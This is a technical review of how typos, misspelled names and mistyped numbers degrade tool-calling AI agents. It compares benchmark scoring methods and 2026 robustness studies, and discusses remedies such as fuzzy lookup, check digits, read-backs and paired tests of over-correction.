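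Semantic matching usually converts each value into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepts two values if their embeddings are close enough. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor propose it to fix cases like Miami. It is risky for identifiers, because two different numbers with the same digits, such as 48213 and 48231, may have nearly the same embedding. A scorer could avoid this problem by using semantic matching only for places and descriptions. It could convert dates and amounts to a standard format, then require exact matches for them and for booking numbers.

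A model acting as judge can take context into account, but its verdict depends on its instructions. *UniACE* (2026) includes a judge's prompt for leaderboard requests. The prompt allows "semantically equivalent values", which would include "Miami, FL", but for text it then lists only differences in capital letters and surrounding spaces, which would exclude it. It also allows the agent to omit an optional argument "if not critical", leaving the judge to decide what is critical. Because the judge reads the user's instruction as well as the expected call, it might accept a corrupted number that the agent copied from the instruction, even though the number doesn't match the expected one. Researchers who use a judge should therefore have people check a sample of its verdicts, counting clean and noisy requests separately, to find out whether it is more lenient on one than on the other.

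Checking the final state of the database avoids disputes over wording. The researchers run the agent's calls on a simulated booking system and see whether the right flight moved to the right day. If the system treats "Miami, FL" and "Miami, Florida" as the same place, either wording passes. However, this check misses errors that leave the database unchanged, such as reading out a stranger's booking, or moving the wrong flight and then moving it back. An agent that guessed a missing date and happened to be right would also pass. The leaderboard's multi-turn tests are stricter because, according to *TRACE* (2026), both the sequence of calls and the final outcome must pass.

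Checking only the outcome also can't show where a call went wrong, a limitation that *Judge Reliability, Propagation Cascades, and Runtime Mitigation in AgentProp-Bench* points out in several well-known benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues use fixed rules, rather than a judge model, to trace each failure back to the earliest step that could have caused it. For example, if an agent supplied the wrong arguments because it had already picked the wrong tool, they count the failure as a tool-selection error. Developers can use this distinction to decide whether to rewrite the tool descriptions or add a check on the argument values.

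All four methods can also penalise an agent for asking a question. Zheng and colleagues make some requests vague or contradictory but keep the stored call the same, so an agent that asks the user what they meant fails because it hasn't made the call. That is fair if the altered request still contains enough information to work out the call. But if a request says only "3/12" and the stored answer is 3 December, an agent that guesses correctly passes and one that asks for clarification fails. Researchers could fix this by storing an accepted action for each altered request, which could be a question or a safe lookup instead of the original call.

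## Controlled experiments with typos in single requests

In two tests of single requests, typos lowered agents' accuracy by roughly 5 to 8 percentage points. Most of the misspelled requests still contained everything the agent needed, so a patient person would probably have handled nearly all of them. The drop is modest but larger than the headline result of one test suggests, and bigger models did not reliably avoid it.

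### An average over four kinds of change

Zhou and colleagues gave 21 models the 199 clean requests in AgentRobustBench (RobustBench-TC in earlier versions) and 3,522 altered test cases based on them. Twenty of the models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. The other is OpenAI's o4-mini. On average, each request came with about four tools to choose from. Averaging the published results over all 21 models gives these drops for the four groups of perturbations:

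| What changes | Types of change | Average drop | Drop for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request or of the tool descriptions | 4 | 2.7 points | 4.9 points |
| Extra tools, most with the same name as the right one | 6 | 15.0 points | 15.7 points |
| Labels about a tool's cost or speed | 6 | 40.8 points | 32.6 points |
| An error message after the first call | 6 | 29.3 points | 27.6 points |

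Zhou and colleagues conclude that models mostly absorb noisy text, and that misleading labels and failing tools do far more harm. However, the first row is a poor guide to users' mistakes, because two of its four types leave the request alone and reword the developer's descriptions, which made almost no difference:

| Change | Average drop | Range across the 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in the request | 7.7 points | 3.0 to 13.1 |
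| Request reworded | 2.1 points | −1.0 to 8.5 |
| Tool description reworded | 0.3 points | −1.5 to 4.5 |
| Argument description reworded | 0.7 points | −1.5 to 5.0 |

The drop for typos is nearly three times the average for the group. The average understates how much o4-mini lost when the user's own words changed. Its score fell 9.0 points with typos and 8.5 with rewording, rose 1.0 when the tool descriptions changed, and fell 3.0 when the argument descriptions changed, for an average loss to noisy text of 4.9 points.

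A drop of 7.7 points corresponds to about 15 of the 199 requests. Nineteen of the 21 models lost at least 5 points to typos. The margin of error on each model's drop is about ±9 points, so only five models show a clear loss individually. But all 21 did worse on the misspelled requests, which would be surprising if typos had no effect. This is much weaker evidence than 21 independent confirmations, because the models all answered the same requests and a few badly damaged ones could have lowered every score.

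The average drop for rewording is far smaller than the 7 to 17.5 points that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor measured on rephrased requests. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because Zhou and colleagues used each source benchmark's own rules, some of which are lenient. For the 74 requests from the API-Bank benchmark, the scorer ignores capitalization. For the 51 from ToolEyes, it checks the tool's name but not the argument values. The small drop is therefore consistent with the suspicion that strict matching caused much of the drop in the earlier study. o4-mini's drop of 8.5 points would be an exception, but its margin is ±9.3 points, so it may be due to chance.

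### Whether the typos reached names and values

A model added the typos, with instructions to make two to four per request and leave names, numbers and dates unchanged. If the model had always followed these instructions, the test would contain only surface noise.

Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, compare 50 clean requests with their misspelled versions and score each pair from 1 to 5 for sameness of meaning. Forty-eight pairs scored 5. One scored 4 because "machines" had become "mchine", which might mean one machine or several. The last pair, a request for a hospital appointment, scored 3. The typos had turned the patient's name into "Jonh" and the doctor's into "Dr. Smmith". The tool needs both names, so this is value corruption.

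One damaged request in a sample of 50 suggests about four in the full set of 199, but a sample this small can't rule out as many as 21. The models lost about 15 requests on average, so misspelled names could account for a small part of the drop or all of it.

The judge's top scores may also make some requests look easier than they were. One request, for a "Lndscape Architect" in Portland with experience in "small space garden desgn", has five misspelled words, more than the prompt allowed. The judge gave it a 5 because any reader can see what it means. But the tool call probably needs the profession or the specialty as text, so an agent that understood the request but copied "desgn" into the call would fail an exact match.

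According to Zhou and colleagues, the typical argument error under noisy text is that the model repeats a corrupted argument from the request. An agent that corrects everything that looks misspelled would do best on this test, because the researchers added all the misspellings. The test includes no unusual but correct spellings, such as a passenger whose name really is "Jonh", so it can't detect over-correction.

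### Larger models did not lose less

The results don't show that larger models cope better with typos, though they might be expected to because they have seen more text and more misspellings. In the Qwen3 family, the models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 8.5, 10.6 and 10.1 points to typos. The MUA-RL models, which had extra training in tool use, lost 7.5, 6.5 and 8.5 points at the same sizes. In the LoopTool family, the loss fell from 13.1 points at 8 billion parameters to 10.6 at 32 billion. With margins of ±9 points, these differences are too small to support a conclusion.

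The pattern in accuracy is clearer, with stronger models losing more. The seven models that got more than 70% of the clean requests right lost 10.1 percentage points on average, and the five that got less than 62% right lost 5.0. Weak models have fewer correct answers to lose, but this explains only part of the gap, since the stronger group also lost a larger share of its correct answers (14%, against 9%).

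One possible reason is that some typos made the stored answer impossible to recover from the request. Models that would otherwise have got such a request right then fail it, while weak models had often failed the clean version already. Luck may also play a part, since a model that happened to do well on the clean requests would tend to score lower on any second version of them.

Zhou and colleagues also used an existing method to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on perturbed requests and tool lists, about one in sixteen of which contained typos. When every training example was perturbed, typos lowered the model's score by 4.0 points, compared with 7.5 for a model trained the same way on clean examples. When about half the examples were clean, the drop was 8.5 points. The margins of error are again too wide to tell whether training on typos helped.

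### How typos compare with misleading labels and failed calls

For o4-mini, the drops of 41 and 29 points in the first table, which make typos look minor by comparison, come largely from a few harsh conditions. In the tests of labels, the user typically asks for a cheap or fast option, and the tool list contains a near-copy of the right tool with a worse price or speed. In the two harshest versions, the right tool has an abbreviated name, such as `mut_type.find`, while the worse copy keeps the original name, `mutation_type.find`. o4-mini lost about 60 points in those two versions and 10 to 16 in the other four.

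Results also vary widely in the tests of failed calls. The researchers replace the result of the first call with an error message, and the model gets credit only if it then makes the right call again. o4-mini lost 64 points after a message that it had made too many requests, and 61 after a message that its credentials were invalid or expired. It lost 8.5 after a timeout and 4.0 after a garbled response. An agent that can't obtain new credentials has good reason to stop and tell the user, so the scoring probably overstates the harm from the credentials error.

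With those conditions set aside, a misspelled request reduced o4-mini's performance about as much (9.0 points) as a timeout or the mildest misleading price label (10.1). These figures don't account for how often each problem occurs, and an agent that deals with the public may well encounter typos far more often than expired credentials.

### A larger test with rule-based typos

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, adapted these perturbations to 2,501 single requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. That is more than twelve times as many requests, and the 95% margins of error on the reported accuracies are at most 2 percentage points. The typos swap, substitute, drop or double letters in about one in five words of four or more letters.

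They describe no exception for names. If John Smith's request were in the set, there would be a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) of a typo in his first or last name. The booking number 48213 contains no letters, so it should stay unchanged. The test therefore mixes surface noise with misspelled names and leaves out wrong numbers.

| Model | Training | Tool names | Clean | With typos | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
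| Qwen2.5-3B | None added | Original | 63.7% | 59.1% | 4.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None added | Neutral | 61.5% | 57.4% | 4.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Consistent tool choice | Neutral | 74.9% | 70.5% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None added | Original | 84.2% | 79.2% | 5.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | None added | Neutral | 82.0% | 78.0% | 4.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Standard tool-use training | Original | 84.8% | 80.2% | 4.6 points |
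| Qwen3.5-4B | Consistent tool choice | Neutral | 85.0% | 80.7% | 4.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Consistent tool choice | Neutral | 74.9% | 68.1% | 6.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Consistent tool choice | Neutral | 85.8% | 81.8% | 4.0 points |

The failure rate of Qwen3.5-4B without added training rose 5 points, from 15.8% of requests to 20.8%. That is about 125 more failed requests, an increase of about a third.

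Qwen3.5-4B must have repaired some misspelled values, unless few of the calls depended on the misspelled words. If half of the requests needed one word of four or more letters as an argument value, typos would damage a value in about 10% of all requests. A model with 84% clean accuracy would then lose about 8 points if it copied every damaged value into the call, but Qwen3.5-4B lost only 5 points from all causes.

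Typos did more harm to the newer, untrained Qwen3.5-4B than distractor tools or misleading labels, the two problems that had seemed worse. Tajdini and colleagues report typos together with six types of distractor tool, such as a second tool with the same name and the wrong arguments. The model averaged 83.4% on this group, less than a point below its clean accuracy. None of the six distractors lowered its accuracy by more than 1.2 points, so typos caused nearly all of the harm. It also lost only 1.1 points to misleading cost and speed labels when the user asked for the cheaper or faster tool, while the older Qwen2.5-3B lost 39.5 points in the same condition.

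Different setups may explain some of this reversal. Tajdini and colleagues let Qwen3.5 models reason before answering, whereas Zhou and colleagues ran theirs with reasoning off. They also corrected a fault in the leaderboard's checker, which could reject a correct call when a perturbation added another tool to the list.

The Qwen3.5 models are the newest in either test, but they are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models trained for consistent tool choice lost 6.8 points at 2 billion parameters, 4.3 at 4 billion and 4.0 at 9 billion. This suggests that increasing size helps somewhat from 2 to 4 billion parameters, but little from 4 to 9 billion. Neither test includes a flagship model from 2026, so how much typos harm the strongest current agents is still unknown.

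Tajdini and colleagues also ran their models on τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer over several messages. Qwen3.5-4B's average reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 76.0 to 71.1 on airline tasks and from 65.3 to 57.3 on retail tasks. One trained model improved from 68.0 to 72.9 on airline tasks. These results can't show how typos affect a conversation, because they pool typos with the distractor tools and the margins of error on the original scores are 12 to 14 points for airline tasks and 4 to 11 for retail tasks.

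### Wrong tool or wrong value

A misspelled request can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool, or to choose the right tool but give it a wrong value. The scores above don't show which is more common, because Zhou and colleagues group wrong names and wrong values into one class of error, and Tajdini and colleagues break down errors only for the misleading labels. Most of the indirect evidence suggests that wrong values are more common.

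For the neutral tool names in the table, Tajdini and colleagues replaced every tool name with an identifier such as `function_01`, so the model had to choose by description. Typos then can't break a match between the request and a tool's name, and the model has no reason to copy a misspelled word into the name, as happened in the LlamaIndex crash. Neutral names reduced the drop from 5.0 to 4.0 points for the untrained Qwen3.5-4B and from 4.6 to 4.1 for Qwen2.5-3B, which suggests that these name errors don't cause most of it.

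The training for consistent tool choice offers a second clue. For each training request, the researchers made two tool lists, one with neutral names and one in which they renamed and shuffled the tools and added an inferior twin of each. The model should choose equivalent tools with equal probability under both lists. To push it that way, the training adds a penalty for any difference between the two sets of probabilities:

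penalty = Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*) / *q*(*a*))

Here *a* runs over the tools and the option of making no call, *p* is the probability of each choice under the shuffled list, and *q* is its probability under the neutral list. Suppose the model picks the right tool 90% of the time under the neutral list and 60% under the shuffled one, and otherwise always picks the same wrong tool. The penalty is then 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 with natural logarithms. The penalty is zero if the probabilities are the same under both lists. The formula does not use argument values.

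The training changed tool choice a great deal but barely changed argument errors. In a hard version of the label test, where the user states no preference for a cheap or fast tool, calls to the worse copy fell by 24.6 percentage points compared with standard training. Among calls to the right tool, the share with a wrong argument went from 12.1% to 11.6%. The drop from typos also changed little, from 4.6 to 4.3 points, as one would expect if typos mainly corrupt argument values.

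The inference may not hold. The model learned to ignore misleading names and positions in the tool list, but all its training requests kept their original wording. It could have become much better at ignoring those cues without getting any better at working out which tool a misspelled request needs.

Short tool lists also make wrong choices less likely. With about four tools, as in AgentRobustBench, a few correctly spelled words are usually enough to find the right one. An agent like Wyrine's, with more than 30 tools, might confuse similar tools more often when the distinguishing word is misspelled. For example, an agent with separate tools for changing a flight, a seat and a meal depends on a single noun to choose between them.

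If typos mostly spoil values, the average drop of 7.7 points in AgentRobustBench is too low for calls whose values matter. For the 51 requests from ToolEyes, the scorer checks only the tool's name, so it can't detect a wrong value. If all 15 or so lost requests came from the other 148, the drop there would be about 10 points. Readers could check whether typos mostly spoil values by counting wrong tools, wrong values and missing calls separately in the predictions that Zhou and colleagues have released for the misspelled requests.

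### When the tool is a search engine

In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested systems that decide when to search and what to search for, and can search several times before answering. These systems have only one tool, so they can't pick the wrong one, but they can skip a search they need, search too many times, or send a bad search phrase, which is equivalent to a wrong argument value.

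The researchers used a software library to add spelling errors to 500 questions from each of six collections. The errors are heavy. One question became "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri", with five words misspelled but the film's title unchanged. They also made versions with bad grammar, informal or hard-to-read wording, or a different sentence form, and asked 12 people to rewrite 100 questions from each collection in their own words. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected answer.

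Accuracy fell further than in the single-call tests. On questions that require linking several facts, QwQ-32B, a model that writes its own search phrases as it reasons, went from 63.4% to 50.6% with spelling errors. The search engine in that test ranked documents mainly by the words they share with the search phrase, so a misspelled word carried into a search would match nothing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the drop was about the same with Contriever, a search engine that compares meanings by means of embeddings:

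| Model | How searches start | Original questions | Spelling errors | People's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Automatically, when the model seems unsure | 37.6% | 23.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The model writes a search phrase | 20.2% | 9.8% | 12.1% |
| QwQ-32B | Automatically, when the model seems unsure | 26.6% | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| QwQ-32B | The model writes a search phrase | 59.2% | 45.8% | 43.4% |

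The heavier misspelling probably accounts for some of the larger drops. Dependent searches are another likely cause. To find the child of a film's director, the agent has to identify the director first, and a mistake there ruins the next search.

Jang and colleagues also measured how much each change altered the number of searches. For each question, they divided the absolute difference between the new and original numbers by the original number. They conclude that spelling and grammar errors alter the number of searches most. In their main results, one of these two has the largest effect in six of eight comparisons. Spelling has the largest effect in four, but it leads the next change by at most 0.6 percentage points.

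When QwQ-32B wrote its own search phrases on the harder questions, spelling errors changed the number of searches by 79% on average. Turning the question into a statement ("I want to know who...") changed it by 78%. Apparently almost any rewording disrupts this system's searching about as much as typos do. Some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs.

Skipped searches are more worrying than extra ones because the model then answers from memory without the facts it needs. With spelling errors, the model skipped a needed search in up to 9.4% of cases. This is the total rate, not the increase over correctly spelled questions, so it doesn't show how many skipped searches the typos caused.

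People's rewrites did more harm than the artificial spelling errors in three of the four rows of the table, although the rewrites cover fewer questions. They were shorter than the other versions and sometimes contained real typos. One question asked which of two films had the older director, and the person rewriting it typed the second title as "Harvest: 3,000 Yearst". Despite the typo, QwQ-32B's first two searches were almost identical to those for the original question, and both found useful documents. Later searches diverged, and by the fourth the model was looking for a Korean film director and finding nothing relevant. The rewrite also changed the question's grammar, so the typo may have played no part in this.

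## Misspelled names and wrong numbers in arguments

If typos do most of their harm by corrupting argument values, a lot depends on how the agent handles doubtful values. In John Smith's message, the name "Jonh Smiht" looks wrong, but the number 48231 is also wrong and looks fine. These errors need different checks, so an agent that handles the name well may still fail on the number.

### Value errors without any noise

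Models also get values wrong when the request has no typos. In an example from *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B received a correctly typed question about Serena Williams but put "Serrena Williams" in its tool call. When a user asked for "a five pound bag of rice", the model ordered five bags. For a question about France in the 17th century, it sent 16 instead of 17, although the tool expected 18 for the 1700s.

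*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) gives some idea of how common such errors are compared with other faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read the specifications of seven sets of tools, including Git and Slack, and wrote 337 test scenarios, each with a request and the calls that would fulfil it. A stronger model then graded 391 records, because a scenario with several turns produced more than one.

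| Part of the call | Perfect | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to use a tool | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Choice of tool | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| Order of calls, where there were several | 71% | 19% | 10% |
| Arguments | 42% | 57% | 1% |

Karumuri and colleagues counted each record with faulty arguments once, under the aspect that scored lowest. Inaccurate values were the most common fault, with 223 records, followed by irrelevant arguments, with 44. The exact counts are doubtful because the categories add up to 360, while the table implies only about 227 records with imperfect arguments. Value errors were also the most common argument fault, by a factor of four to five, when a model from another company was the judge.

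These figures show that value errors can outnumber wrong tool choices even without added typos, but they are only a rough baseline for agents that serve customers. The model was writing tests, so it made up both the request and the values, and many of its errors involved optional settings that a customer would never mention. Argument errors were worst with Git's tools, which have 11.2 parameters on average. One parameter, `ref`, appears in seven of them with different meanings.

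### Restoring a misspelled name

*Edit distance* measures how far apart two spellings are. The basic version counts the fewest single letters that someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. A common variant also counts a swap of two neighbouring letters as one edit. The choice matters for "Jonh Smiht":

| Possible name | Basic edit distance | With swaps counted as one edit |
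|---|---|---|
| John Smith | 4 | 2 |
| Joan Smith | 4 | 3 |

Basic edit distance makes Joan and John equally likely matches for the customer's name. Counting a swap of adjacent letters as a single edit fits how people mistype, but it favours John by only one edit.

Edit distance alone can't show whether "Jonh" is a mistake, because that depends on how common each name is. Suppose an airline has 10,000 customers called John and one called Jonh, and one John in 500 types his name as "Jonh". If each customer writes once, about 20 messages signed "Jonh" come from Johns and one from the real Jonh. Changing the name to John is right about 95% of the time but wrong every time the real Jonh writes.

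A language model doesn't do this calculation, but having seen "John" far more often than "Jonh" in training has a similar effect. With a rare surname, the model may have no familiar spelling to correct to, or it may have several. *Learning Alternative Name Spellings* (2014), a study of searches in family records, lists Shepard, Shepherd, Sheppard and Shepperd as spellings of one surname. If a customer types "Sheperd", three of those four are one edit away. According to the study, databases also often hold the same person under different spellings, so even a correctly typed name may not match the record.

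Spelling correctors were changing names into ordinary words long before language-model agents existed. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) describes a corrector that, at one of its settings, changed "Beatty" to "Beauty" and "Riddle" to "Middle" in Wikipedia articles. A more cautious corrector can miss more mistakes. One described in the *Proceedings of the 17th Dutch-Belgian Information Retrieval Workshop* (2018) flagged a word only if it was very rare and resembled another word. In its final test, it flagged no correct words but caught only 38% of the mistakes, and missed "oncogolgist". A comparison method based on a standard lexicon caught 94%, but about half of the words it flagged were spelled correctly.

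### Looking the customer up

An agent with access to the airline's records doesn't have to decide from spelling alone. Suppose it has a tool called `find_passenger` and starts with the name as typed:

```json
{
  "name": "find_passenger",
  "arguments": {"name": "Jonh Smiht", "match": "exact"}
}
```

The tool returns an empty list. This shows only that no record has that exact spelling, so the agent shouldn't tell the customer that he has no booking. It should repeat the search with `"match": "fuzzy"`, which accepts names within a few edits:

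```json
{
  "matches": [
    {"name": "John Smith", "booking_number": "48213"},
    {"name": "Joan Smith", "booking_number": "51906"}
  ]
}
```

The customer typed 48231, which is John's number with two digits swapped and nothing like Joan's. Two weak clues now point to the same record, so the agent can reasonably propose John's booking, but it should confirm the booking before moving the flight. If the customer had given no number, both passengers would remain possible and the agent would have to ask, ideally for something the customer knows, such as the departure city or the email address on the booking. Listing both bookings would show him a stranger's travel plans.

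In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) call a reference ambiguous if more than one person or record still fits after the agent has used all the context it has. They count any action taken at that point as unsafe, because the agent is guessing. They tested five models on 60 tasks involving cases like two colleagues called Alex or two versions of a document. The models never picked the wrong tool, but when the setup encouraged them to act directly, they acted on the wrong person or record in 24 to 26% of runs.

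The agent made no such errors in setups that required it to identify the target before acting, although it finished fewer tasks without stopping to ask. The researchers deliberately chose confusing tasks, so a quarter is not an estimate for ordinary requests. The method does not depend on spelling, but a fuzzy search creates the same situation whenever a typo resembles two real names.

Agents can learn a lookup routine from failure. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent passed the names "Sergei Kuznetsov" and "Viktor Kuznetsov" to an email tool that needed addresses, and the tool rejected them. The agent then wrote itself a guideline to try an exact lookup, then a fuzzy one, and to ask the user if the result is ambiguous or empty. This is sensible, but the guideline also lets the agent choose between several matches by taking the person in the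 same city or the most recent contact, and log the choice. If the matches were John and Joan Smith, the agent would be guessing without the customer's knowledge, since customers don't read logs.

### Swapped digits in a booking number

A model can notice that "Jonh" is an odd spelling because it knows the usual one, but any five-digit booking number is as plausible as any other. A careful human clerk would have no more reason than the model to suspect 48231.

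If a booking number is wrong, a failed lookup will reveal the error, but the lookup fails only if no other booking has that number. If an airline has 40,000 live bookings spread evenly among the 100,000 possible five-digit numbers, a wrong number leads to someone else's booking about 40% of the time.

*Check digits* can catch the mistake before any lookup. These are extra digits that the airline calculates from the rest of the number, so that most errors break the pattern. Simply adding up the digits wouldn't work here, because 48213 and 48231 both add up to 18. A stronger method appends two digits chosen so that the whole number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. For 48213 the calculation is:

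- 4821300 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 97.
- 98 − 12 = 86, so the full booking number is 4821386.
- If the customer types 4823186, the remainder is 55, and the system rejects the number.

The method catches every error in a single digit and every swap of two different neighbouring digits. Swapping digits *a* and *b* changes the number by 9 × (*a* − *b*) × a power of ten. Since 97 is prime and divides none of those factors when the digits differ, the remainder after division by 97 always changes. About one in 97 random wrong numbers still passes.

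The booking system should do the check-digit arithmetic, since code does it reliably, and return an error that the agent can pass on. A failed check doesn't show which digits are wrong, so the agent should ask for the number again instead of swapping digits until the check passes. Check digits also can't catch a valid number that the customer copied from last year's trip.

Checking a second field, such as the name on the booking, can catch some wrong booking numbers. To avoid rejecting "Jonh Smiht" when the number is right, an agent could treat a name within two or three edits of the one on the booking (counting a swap of adjacent letters as one edit) as a possible match that needs confirming, and anything further away as a different person.

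The agent can also confirm the booking with the customer. Repeating "booking 48231" is a weak check because he has just typed that number and may not notice the swap. Describing the record is better because he knows where he is flying, but if the record belongs to a stranger, the description reveals that person's plans. It is safer to ask the customer for his route and compare it with the record.

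Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, measured how well read-backs work for voice agents that call simulated customers to collect a missing value. In 347 cases the agent first wrote down the wrong value:

| What the agent then did | Wrong values that ended up right |
|---|---|
| Neither check | 10% |
| Asked the customer to spell the value | 24% |
| Read the value back | 26% |
| Both | 35% |

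The agents chose when to check, so the cases in each row may have differed in difficulty. The numbers are still surprisingly low, given that the simulated customers always corrected a faulty read-back. Agents often repeated their error or made up a new value instead of applying the correction. When instructions required spelling, reading back and confirming on every call, success rose by 15 to 37 points and calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

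### Copying a wrong value and changing a right one

An agent can fail by copying a typo into a tool call or by changing a value that was already right. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Tests that contain only typos, like the one by Zhou and colleagues, reward an agent for changing everything that looks odd.

Suppose an agent correctly repairs a share *r* of misspelled values and wrongly changes a share *o* of unusual but correct ones. If a share *p* of the odd-looking values are typos, then

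share of values right = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *o*)

A hypothetical agent that corrects typos aggressively might fix 95% of them but also change 40% of the values that were already correct. A more cautious agent might fix 70% of the typos and change 5% of the correct values.

| Odd-looking values that are typos | Eager agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
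| 20% | 67.0% | 90.0% |

The eager agent does much better than the other agent on a test made entirely of typos, but does worse once fewer than about 58% of the odd-looking values are typos. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* similarly argues that spelling correctors that over-correct should do better on text with more errors. An airline that chose its agent using a test made only of typos could end up with the worse one for its customers.

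The formula also treats both errors as equally bad, which favors the eager agent. A customer who mistypes his name might spot the typo in his own message, but one who spelled it correctly has no reason to expect a mistake.

### A paired test

A fair test would put misspelled ordinary values beside correct unusual ones that look equally odd. It could cover several kinds of argument:

| Argument | Misspelled ordinary value | Correct unusual value |
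|---|---|---|
| Name | "Jonh Smith", from a John | "Jonh Smith", from a Jonh |
| Email address | `john@gmial.com`, for a Gmail address | `jonh.smith@example.com`, spelled as registered |
| Order number | 48231, for 48213 | 11111, which looks made up but exists |
| Date | 3 December 2062, for a flight in 2026 | 3 December 1926, as a date of birth |
| Software package | `reqeusts`, for `requests` | `colour`, a Python package with a British spelling |

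The first row is the hardest because the two messages are identical. Only the airline's records show which customer is writing, so an agent can get both right only if it looks the name up or asks the customer. The test should accept either approach and report repairs and over-corrections separately, since a single average would again depend on the mix of typos and correct values. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on each rate would be at most about 7 percentage points.

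Ray and Barres tested how accurately voice agents recorded ten kinds of value, including names, email addresses, codes and dates, using equal numbers of easy and hard values. Hard names were rarer, and hard codes were longer or easier to confuse. The simulated customer always knew the correct value. When the agents decided for themselves when to check, they recorded 64.0% of easy values and 44.3% of hard ones correctly. Requiring them to spell values and read them back raised these rates to 87.3% and 71.3%.

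Agents had particular trouble capturing rare words. For the same task, they recorded dates correctly in all three sound conditions (normal, noisy and with interruptions) 60% of the time, and people's names 30% of the time. The rates for invented names and medications were 3% and 2%.

Those are mostly hearing errors. A text agent given the same 200 tasks got every one right, including all the rare names and medications. This is encouraging, since it suggests that an agent can copy unusual typed values without over-correcting them. But each main task asked for a single missing value, and the instructions stressed that the record must be exactly correct. An agent handling a whole request without that warning might be less careful. The tasks also didn't include typed misspellings that the agent needed to repair, which a paired test would measure too.

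### When the user insists on something false

A customer may also claim to be certain of a wrong value. "It's definitely 48231" and "I think it's 48231" contain the same error, but the second gives the agent a reason to check.

Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025), in *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, studied false claims about operations rather than argument values. They took 197 conversations from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard and added one sentence to a user message in each, claiming that an unsuitable operation would do the job. A language model wrote a confident and a hedged version of each claim, and the researchers checked samples. They ran eleven models with and without the claims and judged success by the final state of the simulated system.

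When the user wrongly recommended an operation, models carried it out in an average of 36.3% of cases after a confident claim and 27.7% after a hedged one. Accuracy fell by less, because an unnecessary operation doesn't always spoil the final result. Claims in the opening message lowered accuracy by an average of 7.8 percentage points when confident and 6.3 when hedged. Claims that favoured looking up the wrong information lowered it by 5.8 and 4.8 points, respectively.

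Claims that favoured an operation that changes data generally did more damage. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | No false claim | Confident claim | Hedged claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitAgent Bounty 8B | 77.7% | 57.9% | 59.9% |
| xLAM 2 70B | 79.2% | 61.4% | 65.0% |
| xLAM 2 8B | 77.2% | 65.5% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.3% | 42.1% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 37.1% | 41.6% |

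The largest drop caused by a user's claim was 20.8 points, for BitAgent Bounty with a confident claim in the opening message. A misleading note in a tool's output caused the paper's headline drop of 23.4 points, so that figure doesn't measure how models respond to users. The Qwen3 results varied by several points between repeated runs, so the smaller differences for those models may be due to chance.

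None of the false claims contained a misspelled name or a wrong number, so the study doesn't directly test those errors. It is still relevant because the agents could have checked each claim against the tool descriptions they had, whereas an agent given the booking number 48231 can't check it until it looks up the booking. If models often follow false claims that they could have caught by reading, they will probably pass on a wrong number too. The small gap between the results for confident and hedged claims also suggests that models treat "I think" as less of a warning than people would.

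### After a failed lookup

When an exact search for "Jonh Smiht" finds nobody, the error is useful only if the agent tries something different. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that very small models often try the same thing again. Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with 12 tools for contacts, calendars, messages and files.

Gumaan started with correct calls and broke them in fixed ways, such as removing an argument or replacing a contact's name. The study measured how likely each model was to write the broken call, rather than the correct one or two other wrong ones, before and after seeing it fail. On average, the probability of the broken call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after the failure. If each model wrote its most likely text, it would produce the exact broken call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before.

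To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the call. Most of the increase remained. The rise in log-probability splits into two parts:

total rise = effect of the call being in the text + effect of the error message

For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the total effect was 13.9 in natural-log units, of which the call's presence contributed 11.7 and the error message 2.2. Across the models, about 83% of the effect came from the call's presence. The models were mainly copying what they had just written, and the error message did little to prevent this.

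The "contact not found" cases showed a larger rise than the average error in all four models with results for them, but these cases don't involve misspellings. The study replaced a real contact, Dana Bergmann, with an unrelated name, Alex Ramirez, which the model had little reason to write beforehand. A misspelled name such as "Jonh Smiht" would already be in the customer's message, so a model would be more likely to write it on the first attempt, leaving its probability less room to rise.

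Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks and varied what it saw after a failure:

| After a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error stay in the text | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| The software deletes the call and the error | 80% | 33% |
| A short description of the error replaces the call | 16% | 33% |
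| The call stays, but the software blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

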